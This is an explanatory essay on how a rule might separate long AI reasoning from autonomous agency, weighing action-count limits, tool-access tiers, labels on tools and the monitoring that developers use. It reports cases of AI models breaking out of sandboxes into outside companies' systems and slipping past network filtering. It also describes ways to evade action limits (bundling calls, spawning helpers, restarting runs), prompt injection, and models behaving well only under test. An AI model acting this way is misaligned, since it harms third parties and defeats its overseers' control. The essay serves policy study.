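# Where a rule could separate long AI reasoning from autonomous agency

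## What a line between reasoning and agency would have to do

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers have also built software that lets the same models search the web, run code and send messages for hours at a time, and people call models used this way agents.

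Some people who worry about AI want developers to keep advancing long reasoning, for help with hard problems in chemistry or mathematics, but to hold back systems that pursue long projects on their own. A few propose building deliberately non-agentic AI from the start. To turn these preferences into a company's commitment or a law, someone has to define where reasoning ends and agency begins, in words that another person can apply to a system they did not build.

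### How a model answers, and how software turns it into an agent

The service converts a user's question into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens one after another until the response is complete. In a reasoning model, the first stretch of that output is the chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models* calls the tokens in it "reasoning tokens" and counts them separately from the tokens of the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that they are ordinary text that the model writes to a scratchpad, which a parser then routes into a separate stream.

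The reasoning process stops when the answer appears, having changed nothing outside the computation and received nothing from outside. The blog post *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* calls this "isolated thinking", in which the model has only its own weights (the numbers fixed in training) to draw on. If an early step is wrong, no test result or search hit will contradict it.

To make an agent, someone wraps the model in a scaffold, the software that runs a loop around it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

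1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model's output is either a final message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request that other software do something, such as list the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.
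4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the output contains no more tool calls.

One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls this way. When the record of the work grows too long for the model's input, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues, so the input limit does not cap the length of the job.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) summarize the loop as plan, act, observe, repeat, and they do not count a system without it as an agent. They use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that adds tools and memory. Other writers use the words interchangeably, sometimes with "scaffold" covering both parts. The report also cautions that "plan" describes a pattern in the output and does not imply human-like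 understanding. The same goes for "choose" and "decide".

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that when a model uses a tool, it only emits a structured request, and separate code performs the operation. For example, a model needs a tool to send an email. A model on its own therefore has no side effects, meaning changes outside its own computation, but the same model inside a short loop of ordinary code has whatever side effects its tools permit.

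That picture is a little too simple. A model makes a poor agent if it is put in a loop without training for it. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning on multi-step work with tools, in which developers have a model attempt tasks and adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Developers have thus already prepared today's reasoning models for the loop. The loop can also be hidden from the user. For tools such as web search, Anthropic runs it on its own servers, and a single request may trigger several searches and code runs before any reply comes back.

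### One question in four set-ups

Suppose a small biotech company wants to know which molecules might block a protein involved in a disease. It gives the question to a reasoning model on a Friday evening, and the model works on it for ten hours with nobody watching. The company could arrange this in four ways:

- (A) Text only. The model writes a very long chain of thought and then a report. It has no tools.
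- (B) Code in a sealed sandbox, a computer cut off from every network. The model writes simulations, runs them, reads the results and revises its approach.
- (C) Read-only web access, plus helper copies of itself. The model searches papers and databases and farms out parts of the question to the copies, which report back.
- (D) Access to outside systems. The model can email researchers, order compounds from a supplier and change records in databases that belong to other organisations.

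The model, the question and the ten hours are the same throughout. Most people who want a line between reasoning and agency would allow A and stop, or at least restrict, D. If the model makes a mistake in A, the mistake stays in a report until a chemist reads it, whereas in D the order has already gone out. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the general point that agent failures are a distinctive risk because people get fewer chances to intervene. On training, *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking* notes that a reasoning model that learns to game its scoring can do so only in the text it writes, while an agent that writes code can edit the test it is supposed to pass.

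B and C are harder to place. And whether ten hours of reasoning in A already amounts to agency is itself in dispute.

### The word "agent" does not settle it

The obvious rule, which would allow reasoning models and restrict agents, needs an agreed definition of "agent", and computer scientists have used the word in incompatible ways since the 1970s. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from Duke University, found that they still disagree. A 2026 textbook by Mehta lists perception of an environment, autonomous decision-making and network optimisation as the marks of an agent. A 2026 article by Jhi and Park describes autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their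 own processes and tool usage".

These definitions classify the set-ups in the drug question differently. On OpenAI's wording, A plausibly counts as an agent, because the company set a task and the model completed it unattended. Anthropic's wording mentions tool use, so it excludes A and includes B, even though B cannot affect anything outside its sandbox. Jhi and Park's wording depends on communication with other agents, which fits C, with its helper copies, better than it fits D, the only set-up that can spend money.

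*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent more precisely, as a system that carries out a sequence of actions on a task, where a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system runs. This definition excludes A, unless reasoning steps count as actions, and a fixed script that consults a model at set points. It still puts B and D in the same category.

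Lassiter and Bent respond to the confusion by treating "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. This is sensible for researchers who want to compare systems but less useful to legislators, because a prohibition must either apply to a system or not, and the five scales don't specify a cutoff.

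Existing law does not draw this line either. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the omission as deliberate, since the legislature preferred a technology-neutral definition that would not need constant updating. The Act's definition of an "AI system" covers machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". That includes every agent, but it would also include A, so the definition cannot separate A from D. Singapore's framework for agentic AI does give a working definition, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), of systems that plan across multiple steps towards specified objectives "using AI agents". Applying it requires already knowing what counts as an agent.

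### Capability, permission and autonomy

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up capability, permission and autonomy, which can vary separately. Capability is what the model can do, for example whether it could plan and complete a screening campaign given tools and time. Permission is what someone has allowed it to do, through the tools it has, the accounts it can log into and the rules the scaffold enforces. Autonomy is how far it proceeds without a person deciding or approving its steps.

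*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework that ExxonMobil staff wrote for use inside the company, compares AI systems to employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature before starting. The framework therefore grades a system twice, once for what it can do and once for how much autonomy the organisation will allow it, and the first grade is a ceiling on the second. In its worked case, a data-engineering agent scores high on capability, but the company deliberately holds it to a lower level of autonomy. An organisation may also give a weaker system more freedom within a tightly limited space.

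Feng and colleagues, whose work Lassiter and Bent summarise, argue that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. A capability benchmark score therefore does not measure autonomy. They propose looking instead at how much involvement a system requests from its user.

The phrase "allowed autonomy" in the ExxonMobil framework still combines permission and autonomy, and the drug question shows why it helps to separate them. In B, the model has very little permission because it can affect nothing outside the sandbox, but it has a great deal of autonomy because nobody checks on it for ten hours. If a chemist had to approve every email and order in D, the model would have the same wide permissions as before but almost no autonomy. Its capability is the same in every case because it is the same model.

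This matters for a rule because different people control each of the three. The model provider, which trains the model and supplies it to others, largely determines capability. The scaffold builder determines most of the permissions by choosing the tools. Whoever deploys the system decides how often to check on it. A company could truthfully promise not to deploy autonomous agents, yet train a model that would make an excellent one and sell it to customers who write the loop themselves. ExxonMobil can accept a capable system under tight limits because it sets those limits itself. A regulator has much less assurance when thousands of firms can wrap a model in their own software.

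### Four tests for a line

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that policy makers should not use the term "AI" to define what a rule covers, partly because definitions of it tend to replace one difficult word with another, such as "intelligence" with "goal". Definitions of "agent" have much the same problem when they rely on "independently" and "autonomous". Schuett also cites a 1926 US Supreme Court ruling that a statute violates due process if people must guess at its meaning. He proposed that rules instead name the sources of risk directly, such as a training technique, an application or a specific ability.

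The criteria people have proposed for separating reasoning from agency include the number of actions a system takes, the tools it can use, whether anyone can undo its effects, whether a person approves along the way, and the length of task it can pursue. Others would regulate dangerous capabilities and harms instead of drawing a line.

To compare the candidates one needs criteria, and the best-developed set comes from a neighbouring debate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, asked what makes a good trigger for regulation, with training compute as their subject. This is the total number of operations that go into training a model, and the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 of them. They valued compute because it tracks risk, because developers can calculate it before release, because it is hard to circumvent and because outsiders can verify it. Carried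 over to agency, and joined with Schuett's requirements, this gives four questions to put to any proposed line:

1. Can someone determine which side a system falls on before it does harm?
2. Can a developer or user avoid the line by rearranging the work?
3. Can an outsider check?
4. Does the line catch the cases that matter and leave the others alone?

Compute does very well on timing because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For agents, timing depends largely on what the rule covers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* stresses that the model determines its path step by step, so two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ. Set-up D might send no emails one weekend and forty the next. A rule about what a system does can therefore apply only during or after the run, while a rule about what someone has equipped it to do can apply earlier.

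A line around agency may be easier to evade by rearranging the system than a compute threshold is. A developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. By contrast, the loop on Anthropic's servers has a limit on iterations, but when a run reaches it, the response comes back marked as paused, the customer re-sends the conversation, and the work continues. This is ordinary engineering, but a legal limit that applied to each request separately could be avoided in the same way. The parts of a system can also come from different companies. Codex works with any service that offers the same interface as OpenAI's, so a rule that bound only OpenAI's models would not cover Codex running on another company's model.

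*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that every element of a legal definition should correspond to something observable or documentable, so that authorities can apply it without deep technical expertise. The evidence about an agent is often split between the model provider and the customer. When customers run their own tools, which according to Anthropic accounts for the vast majority of tool-use traffic, the provider receives the request and whatever result the customer's software returns, but does not see the tool at work. The customer sees the tool but may not see all the reasoning. Codex, for example, receives the reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. An inspector would need evidence from both parties to get a full account of set-up D.

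A line covers too much if it forbids A, which is scientific help that people wanted to keep, and too little if it lets D through unexamined, since cases like D are the reason for having a line. Schuett gives a less obvious example of covering too little. Definitions that require a system to achieve its goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. OpenAI's phrase "accomplish tasks" has a similar gap, at least if read literally. It would leave out an agent that botches the drug project and sends the wrong order to a dozen suppliers, though the rule was surely meant to cover such a system.

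No candidate is likely to do well on all four. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and that better proxies, such as evaluations of what a model can do, are much harder to measure. They accept this because they would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and generally not to determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. A line between reasoning and agency that decides what a developer may build or release has greater consequences than a filter, so its coverage needs to be more accurate.

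## Counting the actions a system takes on its own

The simplest rule to write is a limit on how many actions a system can take in a row. A law could, for example, require a system to stop after 50 actions until a person steps in. A model that only reasons would never reach the limit, however long it thought, and an inspector could count the actions.

Osogami (2025), in *Position*, a paper from IBM Research in Tokyo, argues for a rule of this kind. His concern is human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe, which are far more severe than an agent sending a wrong order to a chemical supplier, but the mechanism he proposes would apply to any agent.

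### How the limit would work

Osogami notes that developers choose an agent's action space, the list of things it can do, and can leave out anything that is dangerous by itself. The remaining actions, such as generating a document, searching the web or calling an outside service, look harmless individually, and a few of them in combination are probably harmless too. But nobody can guarantee that thousands or millions of them in a row are safe when an agent chooses them by adapting to what it sees and planning towards a goal, because earlier actions can change the situation in which a later one takes effect. He would prohibit sequences of that length.

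Osogami defines an action as an operation that has some impact on the environment, and explicitly distinguishes it from a reasoning step. An agent might reason at length before sending one request to another program, and the whole episode would count as one action.

The limit would rise with experience. He calls a sequence "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that any sequence of T−1 actions is strongly acceptable, agents may take T actions in a row. An agent that reaches T without finishing its job can consult a person and continue under close supervision. A new sequence may begin after a human intervention.

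The step from T−1 to T rests on a short mathematical argument. Suppose an unknown function scores the risk of every sequence of actions, and a score of zero or less means the sequence is acceptable. Suppose also that the scores of two sequences differ by at most the distance between them (a Lipschitz condition). If an already trusted sequence scores −ε or lower, then every sequence within a distance ε of it scores at most zero. A regulator has to choose the trusted set, the way to measure distance, and the margin ε. In one of Osogami's examples, the trusted set is all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, distance is the difference in length, and the margin is 1, so the limit becomes 1,001.

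Osogami presents this as parallel to compute thresholds, where trust in models trained with 10^24 operations, plus a margin of one power of ten, gives a threshold of 10^25. In practice, though, a margin of one power of ten lets a developer use ten times as much compute, while adding one action to 1,000 is an increase of only 0.1%. At a margin of one action, getting from 50 to 1,000 would take 950 rounds of gathering evidence. He says the delay is intentional, since people can correct mistakes only when the mistakes happen at a speed and scale they can follow.

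I think the proposal's main advantage, at least for a regulator, is that it requires little knowledge of the agent.

Osogami worries that an agent may recognise a test and behave well in it, or behave well until some date after its release. Testing would miss both. A limit on the run would still cap how far such an agent gets before a person checks, whatever its aims. But good behaviour at T−1 would be weaker evidence for raising the limit, because an agent waiting to misbehave would also behave well there.

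Also, the claim that any sequence of a given length is safe will always be an extrapolation from the sequences that agents happened to produce. An agent with 20 tools can make 50 calls in about 10^65 different sequences, even ignoring what it writes in each call, and we can observe only a sample of them.

### Why not compute, or the state of the world

Osogami grants that training compute predicts the performance of conventional language models fairly well, since most share one basic design and differ mainly in size and amount of training data. He objects that systems that reason while in use may search through many possible plans before acting, and that much of their ability comes from this search, which training compute doesn't include.

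Counting the compute spent during use looks like the obvious fix, and he has four objections to it:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with this kind of compute, and the growth varies with the search method, the model and the difficulty of the task.
- Several parties may run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other. If the search is partly random, the chance that one copy finds a harmful loophole rises with the number of copies.
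- Nobody can say exactly where one run ends, because an agent can store its results and another agent can pick them up later.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search. Its compute then falls while its ability stays the same.

The other alternative is to measure what an agent does to its surroundings. Safety researchers have proposed several such impact measures. Relative reachability is based on the idea that an agent should not make previously reachable states of the world unreachable. Attainable utility is based on the idea that other goals should remain achievable. Both require someone to observe the state of the environment, which is feasible in the small simulated grids where these measures work. In the open world, nobody knows in advance which features to watch for signs of a coming catastrophe.

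Osogami gets around this with the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which each new state depends on the previous state and the action taken there. Whether the last action leads to a terrible outcome depends on the state just before it, which depends on the state and action before that, and so on back to the start. The starting state and the full list of actions are therefore enough to predict the outcome as well as possible. He then drops the starting state and asks whether the list of actions is acceptable from any starting point. In some processes the starting state's influence fades with time, so leaving it out would do no harm. He concedes that real environments generally lack this property and calls the result a practical compromise.

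I think the compromise costs more than he allows. 

Deleting a folder is trivial on a scratch copy and disastrous on a hospital's live records, but the list of actions is the same in both cases. A limit based only on the number of actions has to be low enough to protect the hospital's records, which makes it too low for much harmless work.

Osogami revised the paper between March and May 2025, and the changes address part of this. In March he wrote that individual actions are harmless under normal conditions because developers can easily identify and exclude the harmful ones. He already called a limit on length alone a baseline, and "neither a novel idea nor a sufficient solution". In May he treated the harmlessness of individual actions as an assumption that fails for some action spaces, since an agent able to launch a nuclear weapon could cause a catastrophe in one step. He added that regulators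 should prohibit agents with access to any such action. He also set out what developers would submit (the action space, a limit on autonomy and evidence of safety), discussed enforcement, and conceded that length is not a direct proxy for risk. The May proposal therefore combines a count of actions with a review of which actions the agent can take.

### How many actions agents take now

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on 200,000 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, its coding agent. The longest unbroken chain of tool calls in a transcript averaged 9.8 calls in February 2025 and 21.2 that August.

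Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) gives the latest count, covering about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A user's prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The difference from the December figure does not mean that the chains got shorter, because the December figure takes only the longest chain in each transcript and describes Anthropic's employees, while the June figure averages over all prompts from a much wider group of users.

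In the June data, Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do. The count only doubled between fairly close control and very loose control. Typical novices set off about five actions per prompt and experts about 12, so a low limit would interrupt experts, who are best able to judge the result, more often than beginners.

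These are not quite counts of autonomous actions in Osogami's sense, because in some sessions a person was approving actions between steps. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026 default to an automated check in place of most approval prompts.

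The June figures also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably includes the longest runs. In January 2026 the coding company Cursor announced that a swarm of agents had built a web browser. Goldman (2026) reported the chief executive's claims that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents ran for a week with no human intervention. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the project's scaffold, which coordinated many thousands of agents. Cursor has put the system's peak at around ten million tool calls in a week. If the agents had to stop for a human every 50 calls, a week at that rate would require 200,000 interventions.

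Other developers report long runs in units that can't be checked against a limit on actions. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Codex could have made a few hundred tool calls in that time or many thousands.

### What counts as one action

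Suppose the law sets the limit at 50 tool calls. One agent makes 49 calls, each running a script that sends 1,000 requests to other people's servers. It sends 49,000 requests and stays within the limit. Another agent looks up 400 papers for a literature review, one call at a time, and exceeds the limit on its 51st call.

The second agent could comply by putting its look-ups into eight scripts of 50 each, without making anyone safer. Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode* documents an experimental option, off by default, that already allows this kind of bundling. Claude writes one piece of code that makes several tool calls. In the document's example, the code finds a file, changes a setting in it and runs the tests. Without the option, Claude would make those calls separately and read each result before deciding on the next. With it, the model takes one step, although the conversation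 still displays the individual calls, so an inspector could defensibly count this as one action or three. Anthropic's automated safety check reviews the code as a whole. The company recommends the option for changes that repeat across many files, which are the jobs most likely to run into a limit.

If the limit applies to each agent separately, a system can get around it by starting helper agents. A lead agent can use 49 calls to start 49 helpers, and each helper can make 50 calls of its own, so the helpers can make 2,450 calls in total. If the helpers may start helpers too, the third layer alone can make more than 120,000. Osogami anticipated this and proposed counting the whole graph of actions that cooperating agents take. A central controller could keep the tally, or the agents could report their actions to each other. He says he has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by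 chance.

A scaffold can reset the count by ending a run at call 49, saving the agent's notes to a file and opening a new run that begins by reading them. Twenty such runs make 980 calls. Osogami's complaint about compute, that nobody can say where one run ends, applies equally here. His own rule restarts the sequence only after a human intervention, so a lot depends on what counts as an intervention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If one click is enough, a person who presses "continue" every few minutes makes a limit of 50 ineffective.

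### Three repairs and what they cost

The rule could count operations instead of calls, so that a script with 1,000 requests counts as 1,000. This catches the 49,000 requests but counts even more heavily against the literature review, since opening a single web page can trigger dozens of requests. It also needs a definition of "operation" that works inside a running program, because a simulation in a sealed sandbox performs billions of them. Counting only the requests that leave the sandbox for other systems would be sensible, and it fits Osogami's requirement that an action affect the environment. But someone would have to install a meter at the sandbox's boundary, usually on the customer's computers.

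An operation count and a call count also measure different things, so neither can replace the other. A fixed script that sends 1,000 requests reflects one decision by the model, whereas 1,000 separate calls give it 1,000 chances to change course. Osogami worries about long sequences of actions that an agent adapts as it goes, so the call count has some merit for his purposes.

Counting per task, with all helpers and restarts added together, deals with the multiplication, but someone has to define the task. "Find a molecule that blocks this protein" could be one task or 30 consecutive ones. Some agents, such as those that watch a company's systems for faults, have no end point, so a limit on them would have to be a daily rate. The model provider can't do the adding up, either. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group requests from its business customers into sessions, although it can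 do so for Claude Code, which it runs itself. Linking the requests would mean following customers' activity more closely, and Anthropic lists privacy-preserving methods for this as an area for joint research across the industry.

The third repair weights each action by its consequences, for instance how hard it would be to undo. Suppose a look-up counts for 0.1 points, an email for 2 and a purchase for 20, with a limit of 50 points per task. The 400 look-ups now total 40 points, so the review goes through. But the right weight for an action depends on its circumstances, as with the deleted folder, so the rule again depends on the state of the world, which Osogami had worked to keep out of it. Weights also score each action separately, while his argument for counting was that danger comes from combinations of actions that look harmless one at a time. The limit would still allow 500 look-ups,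 and a patient agent could do a lot by combining them.

Claude Code already limits the number of blocked actions instead of the total number of actions. If its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Because this limit counts signs of trouble, it lets uneventful work continue and avoids most of the unit problem, but it depends on the check blocking the right actions.

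### The drug question under a limit of 50

The four set-ups for the biotech company's question show how the versions differ. Suppose that in ten hours the model runs 300 simulations in the sealed sandbox (B), does 400 web look-ups (C), or sends 40 emails and places one order (D). These numbers are invented but plausible.

| Set-up | 50 calls per agent | 50 outside operations per task | 50 weighted points per task |
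|---|---|---|---|
| A, text only | 0: allowed | 0: allowed | 0: allowed |
| B, sealed sandbox | 300: stopped, unless bundled | 0: allowed | 0: allowed |
| C, read-only web and helpers | 400: stopped, unless bundled or split among eight helpers | 400: stopped | 40: allowed |
| D, outside systems | 41: allowed | 41: allowed | 100: stopped |

A limit on calls stops the two set-ups that change nothing in the outside world and allows the one that spends money. Changing the limit does not help, because any unweighted limit that allows 400 look-ups also allows 41 emails and orders. Only the weighted limit gives the answer most people want, because its weights were chosen to give that answer.

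A limit does well on timing because the developer can build it into the scaffold before release. The number of actions an agent will take is hard to predict, but the scaffold can count them as they happen and, with a limit of fifty, refuse the fifty-first. However, the harmful action may come as early as the third, and a hard stop can itself do damage if it leaves a database half converted. Osogami's list of open questions includes how to make sure that agents stop at the limit.

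Developers can easily avoid the limit by bundling calls, which has few drawbacks and may make their product faster. Outsiders can check the count fairly well if one company runs both the model and the scaffold and keeps a log. Otherwise, they would also need the customer's records.

Coverage is the weakest point, and data from real usage show the same problem as the invented numbers. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from business customers for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The ratings are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated. Still, an agent that checks servers all night could use up its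 allowance of actions by morning, while one that moves a container of sodium needs only a few.

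## Limiting which tools a model can use

A limit on the number of actions counts a database look-up and an order for chemicals equally. A rule could instead sort systems by their tools. A model can change only what its tools reach, so the law could restrict which tools developers connect to it and let it reason for any length of time. Ten hours of unattended work on the drug question would need special permission only if the model had an email account.

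Limiting tools is appealing in practice because the list of tools exists before the run starts. OpenAI also turned to limiting tools in 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

### A ladder of access

A workable scale, arranged roughly by how much of the outside world the model can change, has six tiers:

1. **No tools.** The model produces text, and nothing else happens until someone reads it.
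2. **Sealed code execution.** The model can write and run programs, but only inside a sandbox with no network connection.
3. **Read-only retrieval.** The model can search the web or a database and open what it finds.
4. **Writing to outside systems.** The model can send messages, edit shared files and change records that other people rely on.
5. **Credentials and money.** The model can log in as a person or a company, and can spend.
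6. **Starting other agents.** The model can hand parts of its job to further systems, which then act without it.

Retrieval can send information out as well as bring it in. A search query goes to whoever runs the search engine, and a web address can contain text, so a model that can open any page can also send out the contents of its prompt. Some pages also contain instructions planted for AI agents to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. Keeping a stored copy of the web inside the sandbox removes the outgoing channel, but the copy goes out of date and can still contain planted instructions.

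Credentials are hard to classify under a rule that limits tools, because a password gives access to other tools. What a model can do with a password depends on the account's rights in someone else's system, which the tool list may not mention. Two agents with the same "log in to the supplier" tool could have very different powers if one account can only track deliveries and the other can place orders of any size.

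The ability to start other agents doesn't always belong in the top tier. In set-up C, the helper copies read papers, as the lead model does, so they speed up the work without giving the system access to anything new. The danger is a helper with tools the lead model lacks. A model whose only tool passes requests to an agent with an email account can, in effect, send email. A sensible rule would therefore give the whole system the tier of the agent with the most access.

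### Sorting the tools, and who applies the labels

The simplest control is to leave a tool off the list of those a model can use. This works if the model has only narrow tools, such as one that checks the weather, but not if it has a general one. A model that can run code on a machine with an internet connection can send email, fetch pages or call a shop's ordering system, even if the list has no tools for those tasks. The effective controls for general tools are the network rules that decide which computers the sandbox can contact and the permissions of the accounts the model can use.

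For narrower tools, developers have a common set of labels. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, for connecting models to outside tools and data. Its March 2025 version added tool annotations, short labels that the maker of a tool can attach to it. Four of them concern behaviour:

- Whether the tool is read-only.
- Whether it may destroy or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding to what is there.
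- Whether repeating the same call has any further effect.
- Whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties, as a web search does, or a closed one, as a memory file does.

A scaffold can use a tool's labels to decide how to handle it, for example by running read-only tools freely and asking a person before running any others. If the tool's maker leaves the labels blank, the scaffold should assume that the tool writes, may make destructive changes, and interacts with the open world.

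The labels capture only some of the relevant distinctions in the drug question. The table shows how a reasonable tool maker might fill in three of the labels.

| Tool | Read-only? | May destroy? | Open world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code in a sealed sandbox | No | Yes | No |
| Search the web | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| Email a researcher | No | No | Yes |
| Order compounds from a supplier | No | No | Yes |
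| Delete a record in a partner's database | No | Yes | Yes |

An email and a purchase get the same labels because both add something and destroy nothing. The labels also don't record the size of the purchase. A scaffold that stopped for approval only before using destructive tools would interrupt the sealed simulation but let the purchase through. Whether anyone can undo an effect is a separate question that the labels barely cover.

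The bigger weakness is that the tool's maker fills in the annotations, and a tool marked as read-only will run more often and with fewer interruptions. The standard treats all annotations as hints and requires the receiving software to regard them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. That makes sense for engineers, who can choose their suppliers, but a law that attached duties to the annotations would need to hold someone responsible for false ones. The maker knows what the tool does, but holding it responsible would add a fourth party to the model provider, the scaffold builder and the deployer.

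Meta's Agents Rule of Two, proposed in October 2025, limits combinations of properties within a session instead of ranking individual tools. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties at once: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

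The rule is based on how prompt injection works. To steal private data, an attacker needs the model to read planted text, have access to the data, and have a way to send it out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. A travel assistant that reads websites and knows the customer's details can follow the rule if a person confirms the bookings. A research agent that browses and fills in forms can follow it if nobody gives it private data.

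This catches combinations that a ladder misses. Every tool in set-up C is read-only, but all three properties are present. The model reads web pages written by strangers, its prompt may contain the company's unpublished work on the protein, and each page request sends a message to the outside.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about such attacks, objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even with no private data nearby. Meta noted that the rule isn't meant for other risks, such as an agent's own mistakes. The rule therefore offers little protection against an agent that goes beyond its task with no attacker involved, as happened at OpenAI.

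### How OpenAI came to draw its line at tools

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every run that used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released could attack computer systems. For the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. They were supposed to stay in a sandbox, but they exploited a software vulnerability, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs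 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had received a warning on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had itself detected the intruding agent.

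OpenAI first responded by pausing its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, then went through the other workloads one by one, so access returned roughly in order from the most limited tools up.

On 18 August, OpenAI formally required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations "involving tools", for any model at least as capable as Sol. The rule does not cover runs with weaker models or text-only evaluations of Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI said on 7 August might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, the requirement covers all inference with tools, including use outside training and testing.

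The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. Anything they find goes to larger automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

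An hour is a long time for software. Cursor's swarm of browser-building agents, at its peak, made roughly 60,000 tool calls an hour.

OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. It did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out, so outsiders cannot calculate the total. The company said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

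Alongside the new rule, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said in its policy newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said companies rarely do this alone because slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

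An incident on 20 September tested the August rule. An internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Its environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the model got through a gap in the network filtering and asked an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's report. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, easily meeting the target, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, so the run continued for about two and a half hours more and the response missed the target by hours.

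OpenAI then widened the pause to all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, in the company's words, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI暂停工具调用训练* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also describes the pause as covering all three kinds of work wherever they involve tool calls.

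Staff reading "defined broadly" would know to include doubtful cases, but not whether a calculator counts, or a file where the model keeps notes. A company can manage with that during an emergency because its own managers settle the doubtful cases, but a statute in those words would be too vague by Schuett's standard. The pause also seems to have applied only to work inside OpenAI. Reinforcement learning and "internal inference" resumed when it ended, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from the ones in which customers use released models.

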